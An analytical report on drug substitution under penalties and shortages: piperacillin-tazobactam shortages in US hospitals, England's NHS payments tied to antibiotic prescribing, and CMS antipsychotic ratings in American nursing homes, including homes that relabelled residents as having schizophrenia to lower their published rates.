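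The University of Virginia's hospital had a shortage of piperacillin-tazobactam starting in March 2015 and a shortage of cefepime starting a year later. Park, Gillis-Crouch and colleagues (2021) tracked treatment of infections inside the abdomen in *Consecutive Antibiotic Shortages Highlight Discrepancies between Microbiology and Prescribing Practices*. The table gives days of therapy for those infections per 1,000 patient-days in the year before the piperacillin-tazobactam shortage and the year of that shortage.

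| Drug | Before | Piperacillin-tazobactam shortage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piperacillin-tazobactam | 22.3 | 1.6 | −20.7 |
| Cefepime | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Ceftriaxone | 4.2 | 6.7 | +2.4 |
| Ciprofloxacin | 6.6 | 7.4 | +0.9 |
| Meropenem | 2.5 | 2.2 | −0.3 |
| Metronidazole | 15.3 | 26.7 | +11.3 |
| Vancomycin and others | 20.3 | 17.0 | −3.3 |
| Total | 76.0 | 75.6 | −0.4 |

Cefepime's diversion share was about 45%, ceftriaxone's 12% and ciprofloxacin's 4%. Metronidazole use rose because doctors gave it alongside the replacements. It kills anaerobic bacteria, which avoid oxygen and make up most of the bacteria in the gut, and cefepime doesn't. Two drugs were thus replacing one, and total use barely changed even though the hospital treated about a fifth fewer of these infections relative to its size. The drop in patients may account for around half of the piperacillin-tazobactam days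 that no other drug seems to have replaced.

Cefepime was the wrong replacement for most of these patients. Its main advantage over ceftriaxone is that it works against *Pseudomonas*, which the laboratory found in only 3 of the 92 reviewed patients with an identified organism. The hospital's guidance favoured ceftriaxone in many cases, but the hospital had sent it by email, with the advice on infections caught outside hospital at the end. Doctors who wanted piperacillin-tazobactam had to call the stewardship team, and seem to have ordered cefepime to avoid doing so. Park and colleagues think more patients would have received ceftriaxone if the doctors had spoken to the team.

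Meropenem also needed approval, and its use stayed flat. In Queens, imipenem use had risen despite an approval requirement when the hospital restricted every cephalosporin. The difference may be that doctors in Virginia could prescribe another broad-spectrum drug without approval. Elsewhere, the same shortage did lead doctors to prescribe more carbapenems. Park and colleagues cite one institution where meropenem use rose by 111%, and a study in which resistant enterococci and carbapenem-resistant gut bacteria became almost twice as frequent.

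*C. difficile* rates hardly changed in Virginia, although cefepime use nearly tripled. Among patients with abdominal infections, 5.3% tested positive before the shortage, 5.8% during it and about 4.5% in each of the next two years. Those differences could be due to chance, and the study was mainly meant to describe prescribing. Colonisation with resistant enterococci fell throughout, so other things were improving too. When supplies returned, use of piperacillin-tazobactam in these infections recovered to only about three-quarters of its former level. Some of the earlier use may have been a habit that the shortage ended.

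### Deaths from sepsis during the shortage

The model of substitution assumed that doctors already chose the best drug for each patient, so any penalty made the patient worse off. A study from the University of Michigan suggests that this assumption was false for piperacillin-tazobactam. Chanderraj and colleagues followed 7,569 adults with suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, who arrived between July 2014 and December 2018 and received vancomycin with either piperacillin-tazobactam or cefepime. According to CIDRAP's *Study finds increased risk of death in sepsis patients*, an estimated 22.5% of patients on piperacillin-tazobactam died within 90 days, compared with 17.5% on cefepime. The difference of 5 percentage points (interval 1.9 to 8.1) would mean one extra death for every 20 patients given piperacillin-tazobactam instead of cefepime.

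The team used the shortage as an instrumental variable, something that changes which drug patients receive but is otherwise unrelated to how they fare. The shortage seems a good candidate, since Chanderraj described it in Contagion's *Higher Morality with Piperacillin-Tazobactam Than Cefepime for Sepsis* as "an external factor not tied to patient characteristics".

In its simplest form, the method divides the change in the death rate by the change in the share of patients on piperacillin-tazobactam. Suppose, using invented figures, that the shortage cuts that share by 60 percentage points and the death rate falls by 3 points. Only 60 patients in every 100 changed drug, so the change must have lowered their risk of death by 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5 points on average. This estimate applies to patients whose drug changed because of the shortage. It is unusually relevant to stewardship because a strict restriction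 would change the drug for much the same patients.

The proposed mechanism is damage to gut bacteria. Malcom, in *Commonly used antibiotic brings more complications, death in the sickest patients*, the university's own account, reports that in earlier work by the team a single dose of piperacillin-tazobactam killed most of the anaerobic bacteria in the gut. Cefepime has little effect on these bacteria. The team had also found that losing them harmed animals. This mechanism is hard to reconcile with Pappas and colleagues' finding that cefepime raised the risk of *C. difficile*, since a drug that spares gut bacteria should be among the safer ones.

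ACEP Now, a magazine for emergency physicians, soon pointed out that crude mortality did not improve while the drug was missing. If deaths did not fall, the division above shows no effect, however many patients changed drug. Most of cefepime's advantage appeared only after statistical adjustments, and critics were most suspicious of the adjustment for metronidazole.

Adjusting for metronidazole can bias the result because the shortage changed who received it. When piperacillin-tazobactam was available, few patients also needed metronidazole, and those who got it were probably very ill. During the shortage, doctors added it to cefepime for a wider group. In an invented example, the choice of drug has no effect on survival, and each period has 1,000 patients. Of these, 300 are very ill and have a 40% risk of death, while the other 700 have a 10% risk.

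| | Normal supply | Shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Given metronidazole | 50 very ill | 200 very ill, 50 others |
| Deaths in that group | 40% | 34% |
| Not given metronidazole | 250 very ill, 700 others | 100 very ill, 650 others |
| Deaths in that group | 17.9% | 14.0% |
| Deaths overall | 19% | 19% |

During the shortage, the death rate is lower both among patients given metronidazole and among those not given it, yet the overall death rate is unchanged. This is because the shortage moved patients of middling risk from the group without metronidazole, where they had raised the death rate, to the group with it, where they lowered the rate. Comparing only patients with the same metronidazole status would therefore make cefepime appear to save lives, an error statisticians call collider bias. Chanderraj and colleagues excluded patients who clearly needed a drug against anaerobes in the first 24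 hours, which should have weakened the bias but may not have removed it.

Virginia's figures show another way for the instrument to fail. Deaths in hospital among the patients with abdominal infections fell from 10.5% to 8.3% when piperacillin-tazobactam ran out, which looks like support for the Michigan result. But they stayed low, at about 7.6%, after it came back. In the sample of cases that Park and colleagues reviewed, the share of patients who saw an infection specialist had more than doubled during the shortage and remained high. A shortage can change care in several ways at once. (Many of these patients did need a drug against anaerobes, so this is not quite the same question.)

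Direct comparisons with cefepime have not found more deaths with piperacillin-tazobactam. The best is ACORN, a randomised trial of 2,511 adults at one American centre, described in *A National Retrospective Cohort Study Comparing the Effects of Cefepime Versus Piperacillin-Tazobactam* (Patanwala, Nix and colleagues, 2024). Kidney injury and death over 14 days did not differ between the groups, but patients on cefepime had fewer days free of delirium and coma. In the 2024 paper's own study of 8,427 patients with septic shock, 21.3% of those on piperacillin-tazobactam and 22.5% of those on cefepime died in hospital. *A targeted likelihood estimation comparing cefepime and piperacillin/tazobactam in critically ill patients* found 28-day mortality of 30.7% and 29.2% among people with severe pneumonia. Chance could explain the difference in either study.

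Chanderraj answers that the harm takes time to appear. In Malcom's article for the university, he says his own data showed no difference at two weeks, but "the differences at three months were dramatic". EMCrit, a website on intensive care, replied that ACORN had also recorded deaths at 28 days, when 8.2% of patients on piperacillin-tazobactam and 8.6% of those on cefepime had died. None of these comparisons rules out a harm that emerges between one and three months, and slow damage from a disturbed gut is at least plausible. But an estimate of a 5-point effect is probably much too large if the effect doesn't show up in the crude death rate.

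Even a tenth of the Michigan estimate, half a percentage point, would mean five extra deaths among every 1,000 patients treated, compared with the three extra *C. difficile* infections that the Israeli figures implied. If the effect is real, a penalty on piperacillin-tazobactam helps the patients given cefepime instead, and could be worthwhile even if cefepime does somewhat more harm to everyone else. If it isn't, those patients gain nothing and risk more delirium. A randomised comparison that followed patients for 90 days could show whether the effect is real. A hospital considering such a penalty needs that answer more than a better estimate of the drug's *C. difficile* risk.

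## Payments in England tied to some antibiotics

In 2015 England's National Health Service (NHS) began paying local health bodies if family doctors (GPs) prescribed fewer antibiotics overall and fewer of certain kinds. In 2016 it began paying hospitals to use less piperacillin-tazobactam. Under both schemes, an organisation lost income if too much of a drug was used, so the size of the penalty is known in pounds.

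### The Quality Premium

The payments tied to GP prescribing went to clinical commissioning groups, the bodies that planned and bought health care for each area. NHS England offered each group up to £5 per resident for meeting targets on cancer, emergency care and other priorities. In NHS England's *Quality Premium* (2015), antibiotics account for 10% of this sum, or £80,000 for an area with 160,000 people. The targets then changed every year. NHS England's *Quality Premium* (2016) gives the second year's terms, and its *Technical Guidance Annex B Information on Quality Premium* (2018) gives those for the next two. The table shows the most an area of this size could earn from each prescribing target.

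| Year | Target | Maximum payment |
|---|---|---|
| 2015/16 | Total items 1% below 2013/14 | £40,000 |
| 2015/16 | Share of co-amoxiclav, cephalosporins and quinolones down 10%, or below 11.3% | £24,000 |
| 2016/17 | Total items 4% below 2013/14, or at most 1.161 per unit | £40,000 |
| 2016/17 | Share of the same drugs down 20%, or at most 10% | £40,000 |
| 2017/18 | Total items at most 1.161 per unit | £13,600 |
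| 2017/18 | Ratio of trimethoprim to nitrofurantoin down 10% | £30,600 |
| 2017/18 | Trimethoprim items for people aged 70 or over down 10% | £30,600 |
| 2018/19 | Total items at most 1.161 per unit | £3,300 |
| 2018/19 | Total items at most 0.965 per unit | £8,300 |
| 2018/19 | Trimethoprim items for people aged 70 or over down 30% | £6,700 |

An item is one drug on one prescription, however long the course. The "unit" is a resident weighted by age and sex (a STAR-PU), because some groups need more antibiotics than others. Co-amoxiclav is the British name for amoxicillin-clavulanate, and the quinolones include the fluoroquinolones. The sums are calculated from the published weights, and those for 2018/19 assume that NHS England shared out its national budget by population. The Pharmacist's *Pharmacies to dispense less trimethoprim for UTIs following NHS clampdown* gives matching 2017/18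 figures of about £60,000 for the two trimethoprim targets and £14,000 for total use.

At the national rate of prescribing, GPs in this area would issue about 100,000 antibiotic items a year, about 11,000 of them from the three targeted groups of drugs. In 2015/16 the payment for reducing total use was therefore worth about £40 for each item avoided. In an area well above the 11.3% threshold, the payment for reducing the targeted drugs' share was worth about £20 for each targeted item that GPs replaced with another antibiotic.

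These are averages, because the payments depended on thresholds. A group earned nothing for missing a target by one item, and nothing extra for going beyond it. The 11.3% was the median for English groups in 2013/14, so about half had already met the first share target before it began and only had to keep meeting it.

The prescribing doctors received none of this money directly. Each group could spend its reward only on improving health services or reducing inequalities. It received nothing if it overspent its budget, and in 2015/16 it lost 30% of its reward if local patients waited too long for hospital treatment. Each group also decided how much to ask of each practice. The penalty therefore affected GPs only through what their group did in response, such as changing the list of recommended drugs or setting up a local incentive.

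### Share, ratio and total targets

A group can meet a target for the targeted drugs' share of antibiotic items without prescribing any less of those drugs. Suppose the doctors in one area issue 1,000 antibiotic items, 113 of them for targeted drugs, and the target is 10%. They could meet it by issuing 130 more items for other antibiotics, because 113 is 10% of 1,130.

| Change | All items | Targeted items | Share |
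|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 113 | 11.3% |
| Replace 13 targeted items with other antibiotics | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% |
| Stop 15 targeted items and prescribe nothing | 985 | 98 | 9.9% |
| Add 130 items of other antibiotics | 1,130 | 113 | 10.0% |
| Stop 100 items of other antibiotics | 900 | 113 | 12.6% |

Adding 130 needless courses of amoxicillin for coughs meets the target, while stopping 100 of them moves the area further from it. A target on total use prevents the first problem. If the total must also fall by 1%, to 990, then targeted items can't exceed 99, and the other antibiotics can rise only if the targeted ones fall by at least 10 items more than that rise. (The two targets used slightly different lists of drugs, which makes little difference here.)

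NHS England left clindamycin out of both the numerator and the denominator of the share, because the sections of the national formulary that it counted did not include the one for clindamycin. Replacing co-amoxiclav with clindamycin would therefore lower the share almost as much as replacing it with doxycycline, even though clindamycin had by far the highest odds of *C. difficile* infection in the 2026 study of outpatients. The omission is awkward because NHS England gave protection from *C. difficile* as a reason for the 2016/17 targets. It probably did little harm, since GPs have few uses for clindamycin and the drug still counted towards the total.

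The ratio target for 2017/18 favours replacing trimethoprim with nitrofurantoin. An area that prescribes 1,000 items of each and has to cut the ratio of trimethoprim to nitrofurantoin by 10% could prescribe 100 fewer items of trimethoprim, using a third drug or no drug instead. It could also meet the target by switching only 53 items to nitrofurantoin, because each switch reduces trimethoprim use and increases nitrofurantoin use. A switch to nitrofurantoin therefore lowers the ratio nearly twice as much as a switch to another drug or a decision not to treat. Adding 112 items of nitrofurantoin without cutting trimethoprim would also meet the target, so a limit on total use is needed as well.

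Doctors had good reason to replace trimethoprim with nitrofurantoin. *Resistance to empirical antibiotics in urinary tract infections caused by Enterobacterales* covers 193,137 urine samples from the East of England between 2018 and 2023. Of these, 27% grew bacteria resistant to trimethoprim and 8.8% grew bacteria resistant to nitrofurantoin. Doctors tend to send samples when treatment has failed or the patient is old, so both figures are probably higher than among all patients with a bladder infection. If the 18-point gap still holds among all these patients, about one in six who switch get a drug that works in place of one that doesn't. In the small model, patients lose a little when a penalty changes their drug, but many who switch to nitrofurantoin would gain.

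The target for people aged 70 or over counted only trimethoprim, so it gave the same credit whichever drug replaced it, or if none did. In 2017/18 the ratio target still favoured nitrofurantoin, but it was dropped the following year, when the cut demanded for older people rose to 30%. The share target had gone too, which on paper left the Premium with its weakest terms against substitution. Suppose the woman of 78 had a bladder infection in 2018. Her GP might avoid nitrofurantoin because it works poorly in people with weak kidneys, and prescribe cefalexin or ciprofloxacin instead of trimethoprim. Her area would have moved closer to the trimethoprim target, while its antibiotic total would have stayed the same.

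*Using text and charts to provide social norm feedback to general practices*, which reports randomised trials of letters to GPs, describes a 10% share target in the Premium for 2017 to 2019, but NHS England's terms for those years attach no payment to such a target. GPs with a high share may still have felt some pressure, because some of the trial letters, timed to arrive on 1 November 2018, were about broad-spectrum prescribing.

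The Premium for these two years also paid for an outcome, fewer *E. coli* bloodstream infections. An area of 160,000 people could earn £47,600 in 2017/18 by cutting them by 10%. These infections count whichever drug was prescribed, so the payment is harder to earn if a replacement drug fails to cure urinary infections before the bacteria reach the blood. But the target counts resistant and susceptible infections equally, and it excludes *C. difficile*.

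### Changes in GP prescribing

GPs did not make up for the drop in targeted drugs by prescribing more of the others. According to NHS England, antibiotic prescriptions fell by 2.6 million (7.3%) in the first year of the Premium, and broad-spectrum prescriptions fell from 3.9 million to 3.3 million. Prescriptions for all other antibiotics therefore fell from about 31.7 million to 29.7 million. Some patients must have switched from co-amoxiclav to a narrower drug, but even if switching explains the whole 600,000 drop in broad-spectrum prescriptions, prescriptions of narrower drugs to other patients fell by about 2.6 million.

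An interrupted time series analysis found a similar pattern. Balinskaite, Bou-Antoun and colleagues (2018), in *An assessment of potential unintended consequences following a national antimicrobial stewardship programme*, cite their earlier analysis, in which the Premium was associated with falls of 8.2% in all antibiotic items and 18.9% in broad-spectrum items. If broad-spectrum drugs made up 11% of items beforehand, other antibiotic items fell by about 7%.

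Sun and Gulliford (2019), in *Reducing antibiotic prescribing in primary care in England from 2014 to 2017*, used patient records from 102 practices and found that antibiotic prescriptions fell from 608 to 489 per 1,000 person-years. Broad-spectrum β-lactams fell from 221 to 163, and all other antibiotics from 387 to 326. Their broad-spectrum group made up over a third of all prescribing, so it must be wider than the Premium's and probably includes amoxicillin. Even so, neither group rose to offset the fall in the other.

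The payments may not have caused all of this. Every commissioning group joined the scheme at once, so there were no areas outside it for comparison, and Balinskaite and colleagues mention several other national and local campaigns. Estimates of the size of the effect also differ. *Investigating the mechanism of impact and differential effect of the Quality Premium* (Anyanwu, Pouwels and colleagues, 2020) followed 6,251 practices and estimated a fall of 0.172 items per STAR-PU. That is about 15% of the 2013/14 average, nearly twice the time-series estimate. *A systematic review of national interventions and policies to optimize antibiotic use* ranks the Premium's reported effect as the largest of any intervention in English primary care, but adds that it did not last.

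Trimethoprim's share of the two bladder drugs was high and stable until 2014, when national guidance made nitrofurantoin the first choice. The share then fell gradually before any payment was tied to it, and faster after the Premium introduced the ratio target, to below half in 2017. Areas differed a great deal. Nine of the ten areas with the lowest share of trimethoprim in April 2017 had changed their list of recommended drugs, drawn up a work plan or set up a local incentive, while none of the ten with the highest share had done any of these. The comparison is small, and keen areas may have had low shares already, but it suggests that paying a commissioner has little effect until someone locally acts on it.

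### Untreated infections and resistance

Total prescribing fell, so a large share of the patients who would otherwise have received the antibiotics tied to payments must have been given no drug, and it matters whether they came to harm. Balinskaite and colleagues looked for complications that might follow an untreated infection, such as pneumonia, sepsis, kidney infection and quinsy (an abscess beside the tonsil). They compared monthly rates after April 2015 with the trend of the previous five years, using 27,334 GP consultations and 5.1 million emergency admissions.

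Overall, admissions did not clearly change. They were 0.7% above the expected number, with an interval from 3.9% below to 5.4% above. The upper limit would mean about 97,000 extra admissions in 29 months, so the study makes a disaster unlikely but does not rule out substantial harm. Quinsy admissions rose by 8.3%, and quinsy is a complication one would expect from withholding antibiotics for sore throats.

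Admissions for complicated urinary infections fell by 22.4% and those for scarlet fever by 28.0%, although prescribing fewer antibiotics is unlikely to prevent scarlet fever. Admissions for diabetes and dementia, which the team included as controls because the Premium should not have affected them, also changed significantly. Something else was therefore altering admissions or the way hospitals recorded them, and it could have hidden a small harm or produced the rise in quinsy.

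National counts of resistant infections provide little evidence of whether the Premium achieved its main purpose. Public Health England's *ESPAUR 2018 report* (2018) shows 35% more antibiotic-resistant bloodstream infections in 2017 than in 2013, even though prescribing had fallen. Most of the rise came from an increase in bloodstream infections generally, so the count would have gone up even if the proportion of resistant bacteria had stayed the same. The count also can't show how many resistant infections there would have been without the payments.

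Resistance may also be slow to fall when doctors prescribe less. *Antimicrobial resistance associations with national primary care antibiotic stewardship policy* points out that many stewardship schemes assume resistance genes make bacteria less fit, so that susceptible strains take over again once prescribing drops. If the genes reduce fitness only slightly, this could take years. It could take even longer where a gene for trimethoprim resistance shares a plasmid with genes for resistance to drugs that doctors still use.

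In the samples from the East of England, resistance to nitrofurantoin was still under 9% after it had been the preferred drug for several years, which is somewhat reassuring. But the samples begin in 2018, after most of the switch had happened, so they can't show whether resistance rose from a lower level.

### The hospital incentive

Hospitals had a separate scheme, part of the Commissioning for Quality and Innovation (CQUIN) programme. The NHS's *Commissioning for Quality and Innovation CQUIN Guidance for 201617* puts the total available for 2016/17 at up to £150 million. *Incentive scheme to reduce antibiotic prescribing in England*, from MDDUS, an organisation that defends doctors in legal disputes, puts the amount for each hospital trust at 0.25% of its budget, or £1 million for a trust that spends £400 million a year.

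NHS England's *Anti-Microbial Resistance (AMR) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) divides the scheme into two parts. The first paid for reducing total antibiotic use and the use of carbapenems and piperacillin-tazobactam, with a goal of a 1% cut. The second paid for reviewing prescriptions, which NHS England (2016) wanted done within 72 hours. A review can end a course of any antibiotic that is no longer needed, so this part did not push doctors towards a particular replacement.

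Naming carbapenems and piperacillin-tazobactam together was sensible, because each is an obvious replacement for the other. Cephalosporins, quinolones and co-amoxiclav counted only towards a hospital's total, although the Premium had singled out these three groups among GPs. The NHS was therefore penalising different drugs in hospitals and in general practice. A hospital doctor who switched from piperacillin-tazobactam to co-amoxiclav improved the hospital's figures, even though a GP's prescription for co-amoxiclav counted against the commissioner.

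The total-use target also gives doctors a reason to choose one broad drug over two narrower ones. When the University of Virginia's hospital ran out of piperacillin-tazobactam, many patients needed both cefepime and metronidazole instead. An English hospital that made the same change would have done better on the piperacillin-tazobactam target but worse on the total-use target, so the two targets partly offset each other.

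Use of both named drugs fell in the scheme's first year. The table gives the median annual change among English acute hospitals.

| | 2014/15 | 2016/17 |
|---|---|---|
| All antibiotics | +3.7% | +0.1% |
| Piperacillin-tazobactam | +9.4% | −4.8% |
| Carbapenems | +5.8% | −8.0% |

APRHAI, a committee that advises the government on prescribing and resistance, still wrote in its 2016/17 report that hospitals were using more meropenem and piperacillin-tazobactam. The committee was probably relying on data from before the scheme.

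It is unclear from these figures what replaced the named drugs. If they made up 5% of a hospital's antibiotic use and fell by 6%, total use would fall by 0.3%, and the other drugs would have to grow by about 0.4% for the total to end up 0.1% higher. That growth would be enough to replace every lost dose, but it is far below the growth of earlier years, so it might have happened anyway. Medians for different drugs don't strictly add up, which makes this estimate even rougher. The fall among GPs is easier to interpret because use of the unnamed drugs fell as well. In hospitals, the named drugs are such a small part of the total that the diversion shares could only be calculated from drug-by-drug figures.

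The evidence that the payments caused the change is no stronger than it is for the Premium, because it also comes from a before-and-after comparison. Most hospitals had to cut their use by more than 5% to reach the 1% goal, because it had kept rising since the baseline year. Yet in a survey of stewardship leads, to which 116 of 155 acute hospitals replied, only about a fifth reported any extra funding for the work, and this was usually less than a tenth of the incentive's value. Hospitals where staff believed they could reduce antibiotic use were more likely to do so, but extra funding made no clear difference. Staff may have been more confident because they were already succeeding.

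For 2018/19, NHS England added a measure based on the World Health Organization's AWaRe groups, which sort antibiotics into Access (common first choices), Watch and Reserve. A target for the share of Access drugs has the same weakness as the GPs' share target, since a hospital can meet it by prescribing more Access drugs.

The incentive then dropped its carbapenem and Access measures, and total antibiotic use moved from the incentive into the standard contract between commissioners and hospitals, with a target 1% below 2018 (NHS England, *Frequently asked questions*, 2019). The incentive instead paid for better management of urinary infections in older people (NHS England, *Antimicrobial resistance CQUIN 2019/20*). NHS England (2019) placed these changes under a national action plan that ran from 2019 to 2024, so these may not be today's targets.

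Once total antibiotic use was the only measure left in the contract, a hospital had no financial reason to prefer ceftriaxone to meropenem. It had a small financial reason to prefer meropenem alone to ceftriaxone with metronidazole, because one drug adds less to the total than two. Few may have made that choice, because hospitals still had approval rules for carbapenems such as meropenem, and doctors had their own reasons to save them for resistant infections.

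## Antipsychotic ratings and other sedating drugs in American nursing homes

The English payments discouraged antibiotics partly to protect people other than the patient. American regulators have spent more than a decade discouraging antipsychotics in nursing homes, where the drugs harm the resident who takes them. That harm still falls on someone other than the decision-maker, because the nursing home largely decides who gets the drug. A sedated resident also needs less attention from staff.

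Antipsychotics treat schizophrenia and similar illnesses. Nursing homes also give them to people with dementia who shout or resist care, although the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved them for dementia and warns that they raise these patients' risk of death. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes’ Inappropriate Use of Antipsychotic Drugs Poses a Risk to Residents* (2026), the federal health department inspector general's review of 40 inspections, describes a woman over 100 who was given an antipsychotic because she carried and looked after baby dolls. One psychiatrist told an inspector that the drugs were more for the benefit of the staff.

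### How a home can lower its rate

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees nearly 16,000 certified US nursing homes, launched a campaign against unnecessary antipsychotics in 2012. It began publishing the percentage of each home's long-stay residents who received an antipsychotic, and in 2015 it added this figure to the star ratings that families use to choose a home. The figure excludes residents with schizophrenia, Huntington's disease or Tourette's syndrome, so that homes don't lose stars for caring for them. Until 2026, CMS calculated it entirely from what homes reported in their regular assessments of residents.

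Suppose a home has 100 long-stay residents, 20 of whom take an antipsychotic, and wants to lower its rate.

| Change | Residents taking an antipsychotic | Published rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20% |
| Stop the drug for 5 residents | 15 | 15% |
| Give 5 residents another sedating drug instead | 15 | 15% |
| Record schizophrenia for 5 residents on the drug | 20 | 15 of 95, or 15.8% |
| Leave the drug off 5 assessments | 20 | 15% |

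A nursing home gets the same credit for replacing an antipsychotic with another sedating drug as for stopping it. Falsely diagnosing residents with schizophrenia lowers its antipsychotic rate almost as much, and staff don't have to change anyone's care. Another drug might do less harm than the antipsychotic, but a false diagnosis can only add to the harm, because the resident keeps taking the antipsychotic.

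Nursing homes leave some antipsychotic use off their assessments of residents. Chen and Grabowski's *Nursing homes underreport antipsychotic use but overreport diagnoses qualifying for appropriate use* (2023) compared assessments with Medicare claims for 2018 and 2019 and found that homes reported only 87.8% of the antipsychotic use in the claims. Some of the gap may not be underreporting, because the assessment asks about the past seven days and a claim shows only that a pharmacy filled a prescription.

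### Fewer antipsychotics and more anticonvulsants

The published rate of antipsychotic use fell 40%, from 23.9% in 2011 to 14.3% in mid-2019, according to *National Partnership to Improve Dementia Care in Nursing Homes Campaign* (Crystal, Jarrín and colleagues, 2020). It had hardly changed by 2021, if the 14.5% that Shireman, Roma and colleagues (2026) give for that year is comparable.

Most of that decline was real. HHS OIG's *Long-Term Trends of Psychotropic Drug Use in Nursing Homes* (2022) counted prescriptions in Medicare claims for long-stay residents aged 65 or over, whatever their diagnosis, so neither relabelling nor omitted drugs could affect the result. The share prescribed an antipsychotic at some point in the year fell from 31% in 2011 to 22% in 2019. This is a 29% drop, compared with the published 40%, and relabelling may explain part of the difference.

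Over the same years, the share of residents prescribed an anticonvulsant rose from 28% to 40%. These drugs treat epilepsy and some kinds of nerve pain, but doctors also use them to calm people. The share prescribed any psychotropic drug (any drug that affects the mind or behaviour) stayed at about 80%, and HHS OIG concluded that use had shifted from one category to another.

The steady 80% is weak evidence for this. A resident who takes both an antidepressant and an antipsychotic still counts towards the 80% after stopping the antipsychotic, even if nothing replaces it. Anticonvulsant use also rose by 12 percentage points while antipsychotic use fell by 9, so even if every resident who came off an antipsychotic had started an anticonvulsant, 3 points of the rise would need another cause.

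In *Association of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' National Partnership*, Maust, Kim and colleagues (2018) followed prescribing for 637,426 people in long-term care from 2009 to 2014, using quarterly data that show whether trends changed when the campaign began. At the start of the study, 21.3% took an antipsychotic. That share fell by 0.53 percentage points a quarter before the campaign and by only 0.29 points afterwards. Use of mood stabilisers, a group that includes anticonvulsants such as valproic acid, was already rising before the campaign, and its growth sped up by 0.14 points a quarter after it began.

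Over the eleven quarters to the end of 2014, faster growth added about 1.5 points to mood stabiliser use, while antipsychotic use fell by about 3.2 points. If all the extra growth was substitution, mood stabilisers had a diversion share of just under a half.

The other trends don't fit this explanation well. If the campaign had moved residents from antipsychotics to mood stabilisers, antipsychotic use should have fallen below its old trend, but it ended up above it. Antidepressant use also ended up above its old trend, as its earlier decline slowed. A change in the residents studied, whose number more than doubled between early 2009 and late 2014, may have raised the use of all three drug groups. Alternatively, doctors may already have made the easiest cuts before 2012, since the FDA issued its warning in 2008. In that case, the old trend could not have continued, and the campaign may have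 achieved more than the comparison suggests.

Maust and colleagues describe the mood stabilisers only as a possible substitute, and conclude that the campaign did not speed up the decline in antipsychotics. Adding the antipsychotic rate to the star ratings in 2015 probably had a small effect. Fashaw, Shireman and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Changing the CMS Nursing Home Compare 5-Star Ratings*, found that antipsychotic use among residents with dementia was already falling before the change. Among Black residents, for example, it fell by a further 0.48% in the first quarter afterwards, from a baseline of 29.2%.

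### Gabapentin outside nursing homes

Gabapentin, an anticonvulsant that doctors often prescribe for pain, became much more common nationally in these years. *Trends, Patient and Prescriber Characteristics in Gabapentinoid Use* covers visits to American doctors by adults of all ages. Visits involving gabapentin or its close relatives rose from 9.1 per 1,000 in 2003 to 34.9 in 2016, or about 11% a year. Anticonvulsant use in nursing homes grew by about 5% a year between 2011 and 2019. The comparison is rough, because the nursing-home figure includes older epilepsy drugs whose use may not have grown at all. Still, the national trend looks strong enough to have produced most of the rise in nursing homes without any pressure from ratings.

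Assisted living is a closer comparison because its residents are also old and many have dementia, but the antipsychotic ratings don't cover it. McKnight's Senior Living reports a study of Medicare data up to 2017 that found no apparent effect of the federal campaign on prescribing to assisted-living residents with dementia. Their use of mood stabilisers and anticonvulsants still rose slightly, mainly because of gabapentin. If use rose much more steeply in nursing homes, substitution could explain the difference, although nursing-home residents are generally sicker and may be in more pain.

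Nursing homes run by the Veterans Health Administration, which had its own campaign against antipsychotics, show the same pattern as other homes. *Evaluation of Antipsychotic Reduction Efforts Among Patients with Dementia* (Gerlach, Maust and colleagues, 2022) studied their residents with dementia from 2009 to 2018. According to McKnight's, antipsychotic use fell from a third of residents to a quarter, while use of antiepileptics and mood stabilisers rose by 17 percentage points and gabapentin prescriptions doubled. Gerlach attributes the rise to doctors switching drugs, but switching would explain only about half of it even if every resident who stopped an antipsychotic had switched.

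Some substitution probably occurred in both kinds of home, but these figures can't show how much because they give only the share of residents on each drug. A better test would follow individual residents to see whether those who stopped an antipsychotic soon started an anticonvulsant, and why.

It is also unclear how much harm a switch does. Several anticonvulsants carry their own FDA warnings, for risks including liver failure and suicidal thoughts. Gabapentin can cause sedation, and the FDA has warned of severe breathing difficulties when patients take it with opioids, according to *The association of gabapentin initiation and neurocognitive changes in older adults*. Maust and colleagues suspect that the alternatives have a worse balance of risk and benefit than antipsychotics. For a resident with nerve pain, however, gabapentin may be better than an antipsychotic that was only keeping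 her quiet.

### Schizophrenia on paper

Schizophrenia usually appears in the teens or early adulthood, so a first diagnosis at 80 should be rare. Yet nursing homes reported 35% more residents with schizophrenia in 2019 than in 2015. HHS OIG checked these reports against two years of Medicare records of visits, treatments and tests. The number of reported residents with no matching diagnosis in those records rose from 6,465 to 19,009, and more than three-quarters of the latter group had a claim for an antipsychotic. One five-star home reported 36 residents with schizophrenia, but only 3 had the diagnosis in their Medicare records.

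The extra 12,544 residents are too few to explain much of the fall in the published rate. Chen and Grabowski's sample implies that about 720,000 older long-stay residents were in nursing homes at any one time. If three-quarters of the extra residents took an antipsychotic, relabelling them lowered the national rate by a little over one percentage point, out of a total fall of 9.6 points between 2011 and 2019.

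This estimate could be wrong in either direction. Someone who developed schizophrenia at 20 may have no recent claim that mentions it, so some unsupported diagnoses are genuine. But a doctor who makes a false diagnosis and bills for the visit creates a claim that supports it. The estimate also excludes any relabelling before 2015.

Theresa Shireman's research group found no sign that the policies caused relabelling. Her study of residents with dementia, described in Michigan Medicine's *Antipsychotic Use in Nursing Homes*, looked for changes in the trend of new diagnoses that would exclude a resident from the rate. Neither the 2012 campaign nor the 2015 change to the star ratings was associated with an increase. HHS OIG's figures for unsupported diagnoses start in 2015, so they can't show whether the number was already growing before the ratings changed.

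Both findings could be right if relabelling was common in a small minority of homes. HHS OIG found 99 homes, well under 1% of the total, in which at least a fifth of residents had an unsupported diagnosis. A sharp change in so few homes could easily go unnoticed in a national average.

Staff at some homes said they added schizophrenia diagnoses to improve the ratings. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia* (2026) draws on inspections of 40 homes. At one of them, the reported rate of antipsychotic use, which excludes residents with schizophrenia, fell from more than 80% to 5% within a few years as staff added diagnoses. If nobody had stopped taking the drugs, the home would have needed to relabel about 79 of every 100 residents. Elsewhere, software alerted nurses to residents who took an antipsychotic without the diagnosis. Company officials told staff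 at two homes to use a "schizophrenia umbrella" of more than 200 conditions, including alcoholism, epilepsy and coma.

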